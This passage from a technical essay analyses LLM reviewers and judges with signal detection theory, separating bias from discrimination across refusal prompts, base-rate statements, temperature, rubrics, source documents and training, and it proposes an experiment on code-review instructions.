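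Those two shares somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Because *d'* is the difference between two *z* values and *c* is half their sum, random error in the rates affects *d'* twice as much, which makes real changes in it harder to see. In raw units, the "answer" and "refuse" families differed by 0.25 in *c*, and the "answer" and "evidence" families by 0.21 in *d'*. The difference in *c* still has the larger effect on verdicts, because it moves both *z* values by 0.25, while the difference in *d'* moves each by only about 0.1.

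There is little data on the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the other ten models, and only eight of the 28 requests given to all the models were unsafe. Leaving these three models out makes the pattern stronger, with shares of .360 for *c* and .063 for *d'*.

The clearer prompts also differ from the vague ones in what they tell the model to do. A vague "answer" prompt asks the model to be directly helpful and doesn't mention refusing. The version with a fallback tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. Some of the drop in *c* may therefore arise because more of the clearer prompts tell models to refuse. The binary analysis also complicates the result by counting a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. A small model sorted the responses into types, and it agreed with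 a human rater on 69 percent of a sample of 105.

Written criteria are probably more likely to just exchange one kind of error for another when a model is deciding whether to refuse requests than when it is reviewing code. This is because a prompt to put safety first gives the model no new facts about which requests are dangerous, while a review rubric can include facts about the project that the model could not have known.

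### Stating how common the signal is

Telling a judge how often the signal occurs can also shift its bias. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts were AI-written. The texts stayed the same, so an ideal judge would answer "AI" more often when told 80 percent but would be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

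Across 72 comparisons, *c* changed by 1.19 on average and *d'* by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The average for *c* includes 24 comparisons in which it couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where neither answer dominated under any condition, *c* shifted reliably in all 14 and *d'* in three.

This supports the hypothesis as an approximation, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers that can tell good work from bad, because many of the models could barely do the task and some ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. The change in *d'* was reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, so it was not all noise.

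The size of the shift would be hard to control. Raising the stated share of AI text from 20 to 80 percent should raise the log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The models shifted by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount before assistant training, and five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount after it. Naming the human share first roughly halved the shift for one model, Gemma 3 4B. A team that tells its reviewer that only 2 percent of changes are defective could therefore make it far more lenient than the figure justifies.

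Bias can also shift without any instruction. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They then shifted some models toward acting by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. Training a model to imitate its own altered copy made the shift permanent, with no significant change in discrimination in the four models tested. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to act.

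### A setting that changes both

Cacioli found that changing the temperature affected both bias and discrimination, although he had predicted that it would affect only bias. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, *c*, the measure of bias, moved from about −2.9 to −1.4. The area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, increased by 0.07 to 0.15.

In these trivia tests, the "evidence" was the probability a model assigned to its own answer. At higher temperatures, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the models also gave fewer right answers, and one model's accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent. Better measured discrimination therefore doesn't always mean better work.

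The result shows how the exchange hypothesis could fail for reviewers, though it doesn't refute it, because temperature isn't a written instruction and only three small models were tested. In a classic perception experiment, a listener's caution doesn't change the tone, whereas a model's temperature changes the answer it then assesses. A reviewer that can open files and run code also produces some of its own evidence. An instruction to support every objection may lead it to open a file it would otherwise have skipped. Its verdict would then rest on different material, so *d'* could change without contradicting the theory.

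### Why code review hasn't settled it

Published results on code review are mixed. In one of Jin and Chen's tests, asking for reasons and a fix did not change Claude's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code. In another, asking for reasons alone made Llama worse at this. OpenAI's broader guidelines raised recall and lowered precision, which is consistent with exchanging missed problems for false alarms. The two versions of CR-Bench differ on whether revision adds noise.

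Many studies report a score that can't show whether written criteria reduced errors or exchanged one kind for another. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), changing only the prompts raised the *F*<sub>1</sub> score of a group of reviewing agents from 0.457 to 0.533 on 100 real pull requests. A single reviewer scored 0.495, so the group scored below it with the original prompts and above it with the new ones.

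A change in bias alone could produce a gain like that. The lenient and strict reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 changes both have a *d'* of 2, yet their *F*<sub>1</sub> scores are 0.61 and 0.40. Making the strict reviewer as lenient as the other by rewriting its prompt would raise its score by half without making it any better at recognising defects.

### When a rubric changes the target

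The formulas assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a defect. A rubric often changes that definition, which can look like a change in *c*, *d'*, or both.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 changes, 100 give wrong results, another 200 work but have poor style, and 700 have neither problem. A reviewer starts without a rubric, then gets one under which only wrong results should stop a change.

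| Kind of change | Number | Rejected without the rubric | Rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong results | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Works, but poor style | 200 | 120 | 10 |
| Neither problem | 700 | 35 | 35 |

The reviewer detects the same things in both cases. The only difference is that it no longer rejects changes over style. But its scores depend on how the experimenter labels the 200 changes with poor style.

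| Poor style counts as | *d'* without the rubric | *d'* with it | *c* without the rubric | *c* with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.2 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defective | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The rubric seems to have made the reviewer much better at telling faulty changes from working ones when judged by the first set of labels, but worse at it and more lenient when judged by the second. A team that cares only about wrong results benefits from telling the reviewer so, since the reviewer then blocks 110 fewer working changes and lets no additional faulty ones through.

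Changing a rubric can change which faults a reviewer looks for, and an overall label of "good" or "bad" hides this. Experiments that compare rubrics therefore need one fixed set of labels that lists the faults in each item and separates style faults from functional ones.

### Instructions and information

A reviewer can't detect a conflict with something it has never seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving each judge the same prompt with and without the source that a text should be consistent with. The judges checked summaries, answers and similar texts rather than code.

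In one test, the judge looked for factual errors in news summaries, which contained 320 sentences with an error and 312 without. The judge saw each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct human-written summary, or with both. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the published rates.

| Material shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | *d'* | *c* |
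|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Correct summary | 95% | 85% | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Article and correct summary | 93% | 70% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Giving the judge the article more than doubled *d'*. Giving it the correct summary alone left *d'* unchanged and made the judge slightly more likely to object. Providing both undid much of the improvement from the article, probably because the judge treated true sentences as wrong when the correct summary omitted their point. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

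A stronger model did not make up for the missing source document. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 checked 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims they flagged and the share of good claims they left alone, and chance is 0.5. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Extra material has to match the item being judged if it is to reduce both missed errors and false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different item, the share of errors it found rose from 61 to 76 percent, but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. That looks like an exchange of one kind of error for the other. With the correct source, the judge found 92 percent of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

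The study also varied written requirements separately from the source, on 166 answers to questions. For the language-model judge, the whole gain in errors found came from the source. Stating the requirements brought the largest reduction in false alarms, 3.59 fewer per error-free answer. If the requirements had only made the judge less willing to object, it should also have found fewer errors, but Kumar and colleagues report no such loss. The requirements may have worked by changing what the judge counted as an error, since they told it which kinds of fault the human labelers had been looking for.

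A rule much like an evidence requirement also had little effect on how many errors the judge found. The researchers numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for every complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by half a percentage point. The researchers introduced numbering and citing together, so it is unclear which helped.

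Other written guidance led reviewers to raise more objections, both correct and mistaken. On a test of whether answers followed instructions, a list of 25 defect types raised the share of real failures found by 7.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable claims, of which only 32 met the standard set for them. They chose the analysis that divides credit between the source and the requirements after seeing the results, because the version they had forecast, which also varied the type of judge, had failed.

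Supplying the right information also reduced errors in the restaurant test by Chen and colleagues, where many false alarms came from judges that couldn't identify which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review greatly reduced these false alarms. Three of the five models still rejected some correct recommendations, and did so more often as the accompanying account grew longer. The account's length had little effect on the two strongest models to begin with.

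A prompt can give a reviewer information as well as a threshold. OpenAI's rule about notification names gave its reviewer information about another product that the diff didn't show. Correct examples can also add information. When Laubrock put 16 labeled texts in the prompt, discrimination improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. The models learned from the examples which features went with which label in that material, and a rubric with sample findings from a team's own past reviews might work the same way.

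### What training adds

Training changes the model itself and can improve discrimination where a prompt doesn't. In the study by Dong and colleagues, training on correct answers improved discrimination but also shifted the bias, so teams that train a reviewer should expect to reset its blocking threshold afterwards.

The improvement may not carry over to other work. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labeled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The resulting model was better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Apparently, the features that suggest AI authorship in a news story suggest human authorship in a chat. A code reviewer that has learned from one company's repositories could misjudge another's in the same way.

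Updating a model can also change its bias. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, and found one too reluctant to act and the other too ready. A team that updates its model but keeps its written criteria may get a reviewer with a very different threshold.

### Why an exchange can be worth making

Even if an instruction changes nothing but *c*, it can still reduce the total harm from errors. Say a missed defect does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, and π is again the share of defective changes. For a reviewer with discrimination *d'*, the bias that minimises the total harm is

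$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{(1-\pi)\,F}{\pi\,M}\right]$$

The reviewer should be reluctant to object when defects are rare or false alarms are very harmful, and quick to object when a missed defect is very harmful. The table gives the total harm from each of the three reviewers' errors in the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 changes were defective. One false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm.

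| Harm of a missed defect | Lenient (*d'* = 2) | Strict (*d'* = 2) | Best possible with *d'* = 2 | Better reviewer (*d'* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 277 | 70 | 54 |
| 10 | 405 | 340 | 301 | 135 |
| 50 | 1,850 | 620 | 557 | 495 |

If a missed defect does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, switching from the lenient reviewer to the strict one removes two-thirds of the total harm. If the two errors are equally harmful, the same switch more than triples the total. Whether an instruction such as "when in doubt, withhold approval" helps therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

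The effect of an instruction also depends on how the model already behaves. Dong and colleagues describe two models that were about equally good at deciding when to call a tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most of the examples. An instruction to act more would probably help the first and harm the second. For the same reason, a review prompt that worked for one team's model may make another's worse.

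Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise suggest choosing system prompts that suit the relative harm of the two errors. A prompt can't set *c* directly, so a team has to find the right wording by trial. The team can run several versions on the same labeled changes, count both kinds of error, and keep the version with the lowest total harm.

### An experiment for reviewers

None of these studies varied the four review instructions one at a time on code with known faults. An experiment could do this by starting with a plain prompt that asks whether to approve a change and adding a single instruction to it in each condition.

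| Condition | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Severity tiers | Label each finding high, medium or low by the harm it would do |
| Blocking threshold | Withhold approval only for a crash, lost data or a security hole |
| Null report | If you find no problem, say so |
| Evidence requirement | For each objection, give an input that makes the code fail |
| Control | A sentence of similar length about the format of the reply |

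Comparing each rule with the control, testing two or three wordings of each instruction, and running each several times would separate the effect of a rule from the effects of phrasing and chance. The evidence requirement also needs a second version, in which a script runs the inputs and discards objections that don't reproduce, because asking for evidence and enforcing it can have opposite effects.

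The test items should come in pairs, a defective change and the same change with only that defect repaired. Chen and colleagues' restaurant test paired a correct recommendation with a faulty one for each of 19 requests and kept everything else identical. Pairing limits the effect of unnoticed defects on the comparison, because both versions contain them. Several people should grade the severity of each defect before any model reviews it, and the set should include defects on both sides of the blocking threshold.

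Knowing each defect's severity would let us distinguish explanations that look the same in a single hit rate. In the next table, the baseline reviewer has a *d'* of 3 for severe defects and 1.5 for minor ones. The other rows show what adding a blocking threshold might do.

| Possible result | Severe defects blocked | Minor defects blocked | Clean items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98% | 74% | 20% |
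| Pure exchange | 96% | 59% | 10% |
| Change of target | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Better discrimination | 98% | 74% | 10% |

The rows differ in how many minor defects the reviewer catches, but it catches nearly all the severe ones in every row. An experimenter who tested only severe defects would see false alarms halve with almost no drop in the number of defects caught. They might conclude that the instruction had made the reviewer better at telling defects from sound work, when it had only made the reviewer more lenient.

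The experiment should score reasons as well as verdicts. Chen and colleagues checked whether a judge that rejected a faulty recommendation also named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and it did in 98 percent of cases. Asking the judge for a confidence score with each verdict would also let the experimenter draw the whole ROC curve.

For agents, the experiment would also need to compare two conditions, one where every reviewer gets the same fixed set of files and one where reviewers can explore the repository and run code. If the evidence requirement raised *d'* only in the second condition, that would probably be because it led reviewers to look for more information.

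Such a test would need roughly 350 minor defects and 350 clean items per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in *d'* in the last row of the table, about 0.44. This estimate again treats the results under different prompts as independent. Detecting a rise of 0.2 would take about 1,600 of each.

Finding "no significant change in *d'*" would not confirm the exchange hypothesis, because a small experiment can miss a real change. The researchers would have to state in advance how small a change counts as none, for example 0.2, and then show that the whole plausible range of changes lies within that limit. Cacioli set such limits before collecting any data, which is why the temperature result could count clearly against the prediction.
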